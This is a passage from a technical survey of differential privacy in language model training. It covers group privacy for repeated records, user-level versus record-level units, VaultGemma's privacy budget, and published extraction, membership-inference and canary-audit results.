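The chain argument works for any private algorithm, so it does not account for how DP-SGD samples its batches. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an exact calculation. Under Poisson sampling, the number of copies in a batch follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q. In the worst case, the copies' gradients all point the same way, so the attacker must distinguish N(0,σ²) from a mixture of normal distributions centred on the integers from 0 to k. A numerical accountant computes the privacy loss for that mixture and convolves it over the steps, as it does for a single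 record. Google's open-source accounting library supports this.

The difference is large when q is small. At the sampling rate inferred earlier for VaultGemma, about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, there is about a 0.35% chance that any of the 100,000 batches contains two or more of the seven copies. The attacker therefore gets more chances to see a shift of C, but hardly ever sees a shift of 7C. A rough calculation, which assumes the privacy loss comes mainly from a single unusually revealing step, gives ε ≈ 6 for seven copies at the same δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would limit the chance of extracting the ten-digit number to around one in 20 million. This estimate is not a certified bound, but it suggests that the chain argument greatly overstates the risk from repeated documents.

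The chain argument also causes numerical errors. To guarantee a fixed δ for the group, the accountant has to compute the single-record ε at a much smaller δ, where rounding errors dominate. Ganesh reports that for 2,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

### The exact constant under pure ε

Che and colleagues worked out how much k copies can raise membership advantage, or any counterfactual memorisation score between 0 and 1, under pure ε-differential privacy. The usual method replaces ε with kε in the formula for one record, which gives tanh(kε/2). The true maximum is

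$$\eta_k=\begin{cases}1-e^{-k\varepsilon/2} & k\text{ even}\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{2e^{-(k-1)\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} & k\text{ odd}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the number of copies, k, is even, and the attacker's test outputs "in" with probability ½e^(−kε/2) when there are no copies. Each copy can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so it can reach one half after k/2 copies. Each further copy can shrink the probability of "out" by at most a factor of e^ε, so after the other k/2 copies that probability can fall to ½e^(−kε/2). The probability of "in" has then risen by 1 − e^(−kε/2) in total. The usual bound is looser because it allows a larger rise than the individual steps permit.

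For two copies at ε = 1, the maximum is 0.63, while the usual bound gives 0.76. The improvement never exceeds about 0.135, and it is negligible for seven copies at ε = 2, where both values exceed 0.999. It also doesn't help with secrets that are hard to guess, because a tiny probability can grow by a factor of e^ε with every copy. Che and colleagues also show that an algorithm publishing a noisy count of the copies reaches the maximum exactly, so no tighter general formula is possible.

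### Sequences, documents and users

Suppose a patient has twelve letters, and each fills two sequences. The hospital trains on every record in every step with μ = 0.5, which is ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the upper limits for three choices of privacy unit.

| The attacker's aim | Sequence | Letter | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether one particular letter was in the data (advantage) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
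| Tell whether the patient's letters were in the data (advantage) | above 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.20 |
| Extract a six-digit number that occurs in one letter | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Extract a six-digit number that occurs in all twelve | 89% | 89% | 0.001% |

All three runs would have the same published ε. The smaller units protect a secret that appears once, but not a patient number repeated at the top of every letter.

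The smaller privacy units give the least protection to people who contributed the most text. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that use a few samples of a person's writing to infer whether other writing by that person was used for fine-tuning. The attacks worked best on people who contributed a lot of text and on people whose writing differed most from everyone else's.

User-level training needs more noise than record-level training. If each user has k records and every batch contains B records, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B in record-level training. A user-level batch of the same size contains only B/k users, so with the same sampling rate, σ and C, the standard deviation is kσC/B. If the gradients of one user's records are unrelated, their average is about √k times shorter than a single record's gradient, so engineers can lower C by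 that factor and the noise rises by only about √k. The increase is therefore between √k and k, or between about 3 and 10 times for ten records per user. Larger batches can offset it but require more computation.

Engineers can train at user level in two ways. They can cap the number of records per user and run ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect a group of that size. Or they can sample whole users, average each user's gradients, and clip that average, so that each user is treated as one record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. One dataset contained Enron emails, with the sender as the privacy unit. Half of the senders had two emails or fewer, but one had 5,049. The other dataset contained book summaries, with the book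 as the unit, which is closer to document-level privacy.

The next table gives their results for sampling whole users (or books). The results are perplexities, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| ε | Emails, per sender | Summaries, per book |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No privacy | 18.6 | 24.1 |

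Even at ε = 8, the email model is far worse than the one trained without privacy. On the book summaries, raising ε from 0.5 to 8 barely helped, probably because the dataset covers fewer than 200 books. Capping records gave similar results, never more than 0.2 worse. These figures do not isolate the effect of protecting users rather than records, because the comparison includes no model trained at record level with the same ε. Each figure for a private model is also the best from a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

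An appendix to the full paper *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns that performance drops sharply when there are few users, and notes that studies commonly use around 100,000. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2024), Charles, Ganesh and colleagues worked with hundreds of thousands of users and models with hundreds of millions of parameters. They found that sampling whole users generally gave better results when each user's examples were varied.

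*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) summarises the same work. A 350-million-parameter model fine-tuned with either method on forum posts and news articles performed better than the same model without fine-tuning. With the exact accounting for groups, ε grew almost linearly with the number of records per user, rather than exponentially as expected from the chain argument.

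Both accounts favour sampling whole users when there is plenty of computing power, but they differ on strong privacy. Charles and colleagues report a clear advantage for sampling whole users when strong privacy is required, while Ganesh and Charles list strong privacy among the exceptions, at least for the news articles. Engineers with a small ε should therefore compare the two methods on public data before choosing.

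Engineers also have to choose the cap on records per user. When individual records are sampled, Ganesh and Charles recommend setting it to the median number of records per user, which avoids trial runs. Strictly, engineers should add noise to this median or take it from another dataset, because it is computed from private data.

### Facts in many people's records

User-level privacy assumes that each record belongs to one person. The Enron experiment assigns each email to its sender, so a person's guarantee does not cover what a dozen colleagues wrote about them. A patient's hereditary illness may also appear in the letters of three siblings. Under patient-level privacy, the guarantee for all four relatives' files together weakens from μ to 4μ, or from ε to 4ε, although the patient controls only one of the files.

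No choice of unit removes this problem entirely. A private model can learn only what many units have in common, and the privacy calculation is the same whether that is a common symptom or a widely repeated rumour.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative for organisations that train on their own secrets, such as a trading firm whose code mentions a confidential algorithm throughout. Engineers list the secrets, mark the examples containing each one, and set a limit on the chance that an attacker reconstructs it. A linear program then assigns sampling probabilities so that heavily repeated secrets enter training less often. In the paper's experiments, this method needed about an eighth of the noise of DP-SGD on the whole dataset, and test loss fell by about 7.5%.

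The method does not hide whether a secret exists or which examples contain it. Someone also has to find the secrets first, which Ganesh and colleagues call perhaps the hardest part and leave to future work. They intend the method for organisations that train models on data they own, so it would not replace differential privacy for the hospital's patients.

### Data outside the calculation

Most private language models start from a model that someone else trained without noise. If the hospital fine-tunes such a model with ε = 2, the budget covers only the letters used for fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team gives this limit as its reason for private pretraining. Private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. Even a letter used for fine-tuning is unprotected if the pretraining data contained a copy.

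The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. VaultGemma uses the same non-private tokenizer as earlier Gemma models, with about 256,000 entries. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from counts of frequent strings. If one record pushes a string over the threshold for inclusion, the vocabulary reveals with certainty that the record was there, and no finite ε covers that. A single record among billions will rarely make that difference. The hospital can avoid this by using a tokenizer built from other text.

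Removing near-duplicates from the data can also break the guarantee. If letter A causes the software to drop letters B and C, taking A away brings both back, and the training sets then differ in three records instead of one. A filter that judges each letter separately is safe, because removing one letter does not affect whether the others are kept.

DP-SGD protects training records, but a deployed system also handles other text. If the hospital's assistant searches a database and puts the letters it finds into the prompt, the model can copy them word for word, whatever its ε. It can also copy anything a doctor types into the prompt. Access controls have to protect both kinds of text. If the hospital later trains on logged prompts, they become new training records and need their own privacy budget.

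### Several models from the same data

Training a smaller model on a private model's answers to public questions is post-processing. If the engineers instead use the private letters as the questions, they access the data again and have to count that access in the privacy budget.

Publishing intermediate checkpoints from a run does not increase its privacy budget. The standard accounting already assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, so engineers can publish every version from a 10,000-step run at the same ε. This holds only if the budget was computed that way for the whole run. A budget derived from a private selection theorem covers only what the selection releases.

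Separate training runs compose. Suppose the hospital retrains every month on all its letters, with μ = 0.5 each time, and publishes every version. After a year, a letter included from the start has a guarantee of √12 × 0.5 = 1.73-GDP. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε has risen from 2 to 8.4, and the maximum membership advantage from 0.20 to 0.61. Withdrawing the old versions doesn't help if someone has kept copies.

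The hospital could instead continue training last month's model on the new letters only. Each letter is then used in one run and keeps its 0.5-GDP guarantee indefinitely, because every later version of the model is post-processing for that letter. If the guarantee is per patient, it stays at 0.5-GDP only for patients whose letters all fall in one month. A patient with letters every month still reaches 1.73-GDP after a year.

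VaultGemma's privacy budget limits only what VaultGemma itself reveals about its training data. Google trained Gemma 2 on the same mixture without differential privacy and released its weights, so an attacker looking for a sequence in that mixture can query Gemma 2 instead. No finite ε covers the two models together.

### What a published guarantee has to state

Official guidance now gives organisations a reason to check such claims. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a final guide, Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025). NIST's news release gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and says the guide can help people think more consistently about such promises.

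The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works for consistent application of EU data protection law. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of extracting their data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use.

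The opinion lists differential privacy as an example of a technique regulators should look for, but it sets no value of ε, and using the technique does not settle the question. Because the condition applies to every person, a developer with a sequence-level budget would also have to show how many sequences can contain one person's data. The developer would also need a baseline κ to convert ε into a likelihood of extraction.

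The EDPB also expects documentation of the threat model, the measures taken for each data source, and the theoretical resistance to re-identification. It accepts test results, but a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

The following list shows what an outsider needs to check a published ε and what is available for VaultGemma. It comes from the calculations, and neither document prescribes it.

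| Item | What the developer should state | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | What counts as one unit, and how many units one document or person can fill | 1,024-token sequences; documents drawn up to seven times; no figure per person |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add-or-remove, replace-one or zero-out | Zero-out |
| Sampling | The method actually used, the batch size and the number of units | Truncated Poisson sampling and expected batch size; number of sequences missing |
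| Accountant | The software, σ, the number of steps and δ | All stated |
| Tuning | Which data the trial runs used, and their privacy cost | Not stated |
| Other steps that use the data | Tokenizer, filtering and removal of duplicates | Non-private tokenizer and filtering stated; no privacy cost given |
| Releases | Every other model or statistic from the same data | Same mixture as Gemma 2; no joint budget |

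Without the number of sequences, nobody outside Google can recompute ε = 2 exactly from the published settings.

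## Attacks on language models trained with DP-SGD

Google's VaultGemma team tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, drawn from across the data sources. A sample counted as exactly memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens without an error. It counted as approximately memorised if the output was within an edit distance of 10%, meaning that inserting, deleting or replacing at most 10% of the tokens would turn it into the original.

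VaultGemma completed no sample in either sense. According to *VaultGemma*, every non-private Gemma model completed some, though newer models completed fewer. VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe, so newer training methods do not explain its result.

Google writes on the model's download page that the finding "strongly validates" DP-SGD as a way to prevent the retention of individual examples. The finding is good evidence about typical text. If the samples represent the training mixture, zero completions in a million put the true rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, about 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences in the mixture would still be memorised.

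VaultGemma's lower ability may also explain part of the difference from other Gemma models. It performs about as well on standard benchmarks as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and a weaker model completes fewer predictable passages, whether or not it was trained on them.

### Text that occurs many times

A random sample of web text probably consists mostly of passages that occur only once, and language models rarely memorise those even when trained without differential privacy. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text.

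The test started from 15,000 passages in an existing extraction benchmark. The first 50 tokens of each passage have only one continuation in the Pile. The benchmark leaves out continuations that repeat the same few tokens or already appear in the prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokenizer, 14,460 passages remained. The table shows how many of them each model completed. The five attempts used random sampling, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

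| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma thus completed about 1,100 passages exactly, a rate 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, it still completed 4.3% of the passages.

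The 30% difference is a poor measure of how much memorisation DP-SGD prevented. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size but was trained on different data. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm whether or how often a given passage occurs in it. Because the benchmark contains only frequent passages, the 7.6% does not apply to typical documents.

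Models can also complete text that was not in their training data, as GPT-2 did in Carlini and colleagues' comparison. The benchmark's filters should remove most of the easily predicted passages, but some of VaultGemma's 7.6% probably still reflects ordinary prediction rather than memorisation.

VaultGemma almost certainly memorised at least one of the completions. Given the first half of a cryptographic hash, it produced the second half, which no model could work out from general knowledge of text. But the hash is part of a standard snippet for loading a common JavaScript library, and developers have pasted that snippet into a great many web pages.

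Strings like this one can be used to measure the baseline. Rossi et al. (2025) point out in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* that hashes, SSH keys and shortened links occur naturally in training data, and that anyone can generate unlimited new ones in the same format. If a model assigns much higher probability to the real hashes than to the new ones, it must have learned them from its training text.

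Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 simple requests for contact details to VaultGemma and matched two of the answers to real people. They call this result uncalibrated because, without the training data, nobody can tell whether the model had memorised the details.

They are right that a uniform sample reveals little about the most repeated text. But their claim that Google's test structurally avoids the sequences most likely to be memorised goes a little too far, since the non-private Gemma models completed some of the samples in the same test.

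Neither result contradicts VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 for a single sequence. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may well occur in dozens of sequences in a 13-trillion-token mixture, and group privacy gives no limit on extraction for a passage with thirteen or more copies. The guarantee makes extraction extremely unlikely for a passage that occurs once and is practically impossible to guess, so Google's result of zero is expected for most of the sample. On any repeated or predictable text in the sample, VaultGemma did better than the guarantee requires.

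### From attack success to a lower limit on ε

Neither test gives a value for ε, because nobody knows how often a model without the text in its training data would have completed it. In an audit, the evaluator plants canaries whose baseline is known. The bound on extraction can then be turned around. If attackers recover a planted secret with probability p, and the chance of guessing it is κ, then

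$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \log\frac{p-\delta}{\kappa}$$

Suppose each canary contains a random nine-digit number, and the attacker recovers one in a hundred of these numbers with a single guess each. Then κ is 10⁻⁹, and ε must be at least about 16. If the secret is a phrase that anyone could guess half the time, even a perfect attack proves only that ε is at least 0.69. From this, Che and colleagues derive the general condition that an extraction audit can disprove a claimed budget only if the planted secret is sufficiently hard to guess.

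Membership audits are more common, because a canary's presence in the training data may be detectable long before the model reproduces the canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) published an audit method that needs only one training run. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models as follows.

1. Create 1,000 canaries and insert a random half of them into the training data.
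2. Train the model once with DP-SGD.
3. Measure the model's loss on all 1,000 canaries and guess "in" or "out" for the 100 clearest cases.
4. Count the correct guesses and look up the smallest ε that could plausibly have produced so many.

Step 4 uses the maximum probability of correctly guessing between two equally likely values, which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) under pure ε-differential privacy. This is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. If 84 of the 100 guesses are correct, the evaluator can state with 99% confidence that ε is at least 1.0, because a run with ε below about 1.0 would score that high less than 1% of the time. With 62 or fewer correct guesses, the lower limit on ε is zero.

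The number of guesses also limits how large a lower bound on ε an attack can establish. With ε = 3, an attacker could get all 100 guesses right about 1% of the time. A perfect score therefore shows only that ε is at least 2.99, even if the true ε is infinite. Panda and colleagues give this figure for δ = 10⁻⁵.

If an audit's lower bound on ε is above the published ε, the guarantee is false, and either the software or the accounting contains an error. A lower bound below the published ε is consistent with the guarantee but does not confirm it.

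### Canaries in fine-tuned models

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with ε = 4 on two datasets, one of conversations in which people describe themselves and one of restaurant descriptions. For each dataset, they trained one model by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Their attacker saw only the probabilities that the finished model assigns to text, far less than the accounting assumes an attacker can see.

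The most reliable canary was a string of random tokens followed by a token the researchers had added to the vocabulary. No other training text contains that token, so a model that learns to predict it must have trained on a canary. In the four training runs, these canaries gave lower limits between 0.54 and 1.01 at 99% confidence. Canaries that ended in a random token from the existing vocabulary gave a lower limit of zero in every run.

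The audit also depended on favourable training conditions. Each canary entered about 100 of the 1,000 steps. When Panda and colleagues trained for only ten steps, so that each canary entered about one, the lower limit fell to zero, even though they had reduced the noise to keep ε at 4. It was also zero when they trained the model to predict the whole canary, as in pretraining, instead of only its last token. VaultGemma was trained on whole sequences, each of which entered about four steps, so this audit would probably have given a lower limit of zero for it too.

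Larger models gave similar results. With the same budget and the new-token canaries, the lower limit was 1.08 for GPT-2 Large, 1.00 for GPT-2 XL and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

### Planted and natural records

Some artificial canaries end in a token that no other example uses, which is rare in real text. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared artificial canaries with real text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails using LoRA, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.4% of the clipping norm. For each type of canary, they inserted 3,000 examples once each and held out another 3,000.

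At this noise level, the accounting guarantees effectively no protection. If an email entered all 2,700 steps, the run would be about 13,000-GDP. Under the more realistic assumption that it enters five, μ is still √5/0.0039, or about 570, and any μ above 7 already allows near-perfect detection.

The attack did far worse than that. Mitchell and colleagues call leakage concerning when the measured μ is above 1.35, which corresponds to detecting 75% of the inserted records at a false positive rate of 25%. Only inserted records written by Gemma itself exceeded this threshold. Real Enron emails, random tokens and template sentences filled with invented personal details all stayed below it. The audit could have measured a μ of up to 7.17, so its upper limit does not explain the low values.

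The next table puts these results beside those for GPT-2, which come from full fine-tuning on conversations.

| Model and stated budget | Record | Measured privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ε = 4 | Random tokens, then a new token | ε ≥ 0.66 |
| GPT-2, ε = 4 | Real text, then a new token | ε ≥ 0.28 |
| GPT-2, ε = 4 | Random tokens, then an ordinary token | ε ≥ 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, μ ≈ 572 | Text written by Gemma | μ above 1.35 |
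| Gemma 3 1B, μ ≈ 572 | Real emails | μ below 1.35 |

The figures for Gemma are estimates, while those for GPT-2 are lower bounds at 99% confidence. In both cases, records that resemble real data leaked less than the best canaries. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an evaluator who had planted only real emails or random strings might have concluded that this noise level was safe.

A hospital can use canaries that look like real letters to estimate roughly the risk to a typical patient, and artificial ones to represent a patient whose letter is exceptionally easy to recognise.

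### Extraction after private fine-tuning

An early test suggested that DP-SGD stops the extraction of repeated secrets. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) planted secrets in user instructions 1, 10 or 100 times, then searched for them in 100,000 new instructions generated from each trained model. Models trained without privacy leaked the secrets that occurred 10 or 100 times, while models trained with DP-SGD leaked none.

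In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied repetition more systematically. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on 75,000 examples of news classification, logical inference and personal data detection. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to this data, each with the text that came before it in the original record. Each secret occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker supplied the preceding text and succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the model's answer.

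They trained every model in three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the share of secrets extracted, averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy on the inference task, where random guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Normal, 10 copies | Normal, 50 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | DP-SGD, 50 copies | Accuracy, normal → DP-SGD |
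|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 62% | 83% | 0% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 46% | 45% | 0% | 54% → 32% |

The attacker extracted no secrets from the DP-SGD models in 9,600 attempts across all models, frequencies and runs. Drawing ten random samples per secret also extracted none. The clipping results show that noise was needed to prevent extraction, at least for heavily repeated secrets.

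VaultGemma's row also shows that private pretraining does not protect text added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model leaked nearly half of the secrets that occurred 50 times. In separate runs with settings tuned for each model, it leaked 97.5%.

The guarantee does not explain why no secrets leaked at 50 copies, because with ε = 5 for one copy, group privacy gives no useful limit for 50. The private models may have leaked nothing because they had learned very little. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and a model that has not learned its task is unlikely to have learned phone numbers. Gemma 2 2B is better evidence that DP-SGD prevented leakage, because it kept most of its accuracy. In the separately tuned runs, it reached 79% accuracy at ε = 5 and still leaked nothing, while the normal version leaked 97.5% of the secrets with 50 copies.

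The zero extraction rates for secrets that occurred once mean little, because even without privacy the attacker extracted fewer than 1% of them from any model in the main experiment. Noor and colleagues acknowledge that stronger prompting or many more samples might reveal more. They tried several training configurations before fixing the final ones, but their ε is the target for a single run.

### Membership attacks after private fine-tuning

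Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report much more leakage in a broader benchmark, *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models, mainly Pythia 1B, on six datasets with four methods. They scored membership attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing.

The strongest attacker trains a shadow model, a second copy of Pythia fine-tuned in the same way on other records from the same dataset, and compares its predictions with the target model's. The weaker attacker compares the target only with the original Pythia. The table gives averages over methods and datasets, separately for data that resemble Pythia's training data and data that do not.

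| Attacker | Data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a shadow model | Similar | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| Has a shadow model | Different | 98% | 73% | 61% |
| Has the original model only | Similar | 97% | 55% | 51% |
| Has the original model only | Different | 88% | 51% | 51% |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk and that practical protection may need ε below 0.1. But the shadow-model figures at ε = 0.1 cannot be correct measurements of membership leakage under that budget. The same formula that limits a single guess limits the AUC to at most about 52.5% at ε = 0.1. The averages are well above that, and the AUC for full fine-tuning on GitHub code reached 80%.

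Two possible explanations are that the training did not meet its stated budget, or that the attack picked up differences between the two groups of records unrelated to membership. Choosing the attack's parameters for the best AUC would exaggerate such differences. Either problem could also affect the figures for ε = 8, so they are weak evidence about how much a correct run at that budget leaks. The results for the weaker attacker stay within the limit.

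The benchmark also tested extraction with canaries. It ranked each planted secret among alternatives by how probable the model found it, and converted the rank to a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A secret ranked first among 256 candidates has an exposure of 8. If ranks are random and there are many candidates, the average exposure is log₂e, or about 1.44. Marek and colleagues measured about 1.44 at ε = 0.1, so this test detected no memorisation.

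### Slack in the theory

Measured limits lie below budgets partly because most of these attacks use only the finished model and ordinary training data, while the accountant's bound also holds against a much stronger attacker.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) estimates how much this matters when developers publish only the final weights. The estimate treats the loss as linear, so a record's gradient is the same at every step. The attacker then sees only the total of all the steps, and noise from the other steps hides any single step that had unusually little noise in the revealing direction. The estimate predicted audit results well in experiments that fine-tuned Gemma 2 on conversations.

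The figures below are a new calculation that applies the same reasoning to VaultGemma. A typical sequence enters about four steps and shifts the total by up to 4C, while the noise from all 100,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 194C. This gives μ ≈ 0.021, or an ε of about 0.1 instead of 2.0. The lower ε is not a guarantee, because real networks are not linear and a record's influence on early steps can change the gradients in later ones.

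The estimate makes almost no difference for Panda and colleagues' runs. They used much more noise per step, and each canary entered about a tenth of the steps, so no single step revealed much. An attacker who saw every step would learn little more than one who saw only the total.

Much of the gap in that audit comes instead from how it converts guesses into ε. With Gaussian noise, ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.92. An attacker who extracted all the evidence this μ allows about every canary would guess correctly on about 88 of the 100 clearest cases, and the audit would report ε of about 1.3. The measured 1.01 is therefore close to the most this audit could be expected to find. The rest of the stated budget depends on outcomes about as rare as δ, which cannot be detected with a hundred guesses. Auditors who report μ, as Mitchell and colleagues do, avoid much of this gap.

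### Weak attacks

The other interpretation is that better attacks would find more memorisation. Panda and colleagues showed that changing only the canary had a large effect on a Qwen2.5 0.5B model fine-tuned without DP-SGD. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 4.2% of random canaries and 49.6% of canaries containing a new token. Testing only the random canaries would have suggested that the model had memorised very little.

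Research on image models has found similar results. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), random canaries gave an average measured ε of only about 0.5 for a privately fine-tuned classifier with a budget of ε = 8. Canaries optimised to be easy to detect raised the measured ε, several-fold in some audits. The improvement was less consistent at a budget of ε = 1, where the noise hides more of the signal.

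Membership attacks on large pretrained models are weak even when the models have no privacy protection. Panda and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Duan and others that found these attacks largely ineffective, partly because such models usually see each text only once. Many earlier attacks succeeded because they compared members with non-members of a different kind, such as older articles with newer ones. Even Hayes and Shumailov's much stronger attack stayed below an AUC of 70% in practical settings.

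Membership inference attacks are improving. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a 2025 attack that tracks how a model's predictions change through a text, and reports nearly double the detection accuracy of earlier methods. A privately trained model that resists today's attacks may not resist later ones, which people could still run on published weights because nobody can withdraw them.

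Attackers can also extract text from models that pass membership tests. Che and colleagues reproduced their trigger-phrase example with a billion-parameter model, but it required a dishonest developer who also controlled how the model was served. Noor and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in honestly trained models. In models trained without noise, the best membership score had only a 69% chance of ranking a secret that the attacker extracted above one that the attacker failed to extract.

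A failed attack is more informative if the same attack succeeds on a similar model trained without noise. Noor and colleagues meet that standard for secrets with 50 copies. Google partly meets it, because it ran its test on other Gemma models. A failed membership attack on VaultGemma alone would show very little, because the attack would probably also fail on a non-private model of the same size.

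## Why models with the same budget memorise different amounts

Two models trained on the same data with the same ε can memorise very different amounts. The accountant does not use the learning rate to calculate ε, and it returns the same ε for many combinations of batch size, number of steps and noise. All of these settings affect what a model learns from a record.

### One budget, many training runs

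*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) calculates the noise multiplier σ that different runs need for the same budget. The table shows three runs on 180,000 records with batches of 4,096, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The last two columns are new calculations. The estimate of μ uses the linear approximation from *The Last Iterate Advantage*.

| Steps | σ | Average number of steps that use a given record | Estimated μ for the final weights |
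|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 11 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 46 | 0.71 |

The longest run uses each record 13 times as often as the shortest, with less than twice the noise per step. By this estimate, an attacker who sees only the final weights has a maximum membership advantage of 0.28 for the longest run and 0.14 for the shortest. Much of the shortest run's budget accounts for rare single steps that reveal a lot, and this attacker never sees those steps.

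The learning rate η works differently. Suppose a model names an author's genre correctly only if one of its weights rises above 1. Training on the author's record pushes that weight up by 2η in total, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 4η. An attacker who knows η can divide it out, so the weight is 0.5-GDP at every learning rate. But the model's answer depends on the size of the weight:

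| Learning rate | Correct answer, record in training | Correct answer, record not in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |

The higher learning rate makes a correct answer far more likely, and the record now changes that probability by 19 percentage points instead of 1.7. Both rows satisfy exactly the same privacy guarantee. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a memorisation score can vary widely under the same budget.

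### Experiments on emails and invented authors

Hu and colleagues measured this variation in two settings. They fine-tuned small and large versions of GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 models, mainly the 7B version, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The budgets ranged from ε = 1 to ε = 16. For each setting they tried 15 to 75 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusted σ to keep ε fixed, and repeated each run with three or four random seeds.

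The comparison includes only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained model. This excludes models that leak no training data because they learned nothing from it.

The secrets were 13 strings from the emails, such as phone numbers and signatures, and the genres of 52 authors. Three scores measured memorisation:

- The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A 30-token secret that a 10-token prompt produces scores 3.
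- The verbatim memorisation ratio is the share of ten random samples that complete a secret exactly from its beginning.
- The attribute inference ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a question about what they write.

At ε = 8, some Llama 2 7B models trained on the largest version of the author data revealed few of the genres, while others revealed more than 80% of them. The pretrained model scored 13.5%.

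Random seeds explain only part of the spread. For the small GPT-2 at ε = 8, the compression ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41 across settings and 0.19 across seeds. At ε = 1 both figures were 0.06, so under the strictest budget the choice of settings mattered no more than the choice of seed.

The spread grew with ε, model size and the number of paraphrased copies of the data, and it was larger for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. When Hu and colleagues doubled the author data by inventing new authors instead of paraphrasing, the spread was smaller than with the original data.

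### Batch size, steps and learning rate

To separate the effects of the three settings, Hu and colleagues regressed the memorisation scores on the settings' logarithms, for the small GPT-2 at ε = 4 and for Llama 2 7B at ε = 16. The table shows the effect of doubling one setting while σ adjusts to keep ε fixed, calculated from their coefficients assuming natural logarithms.

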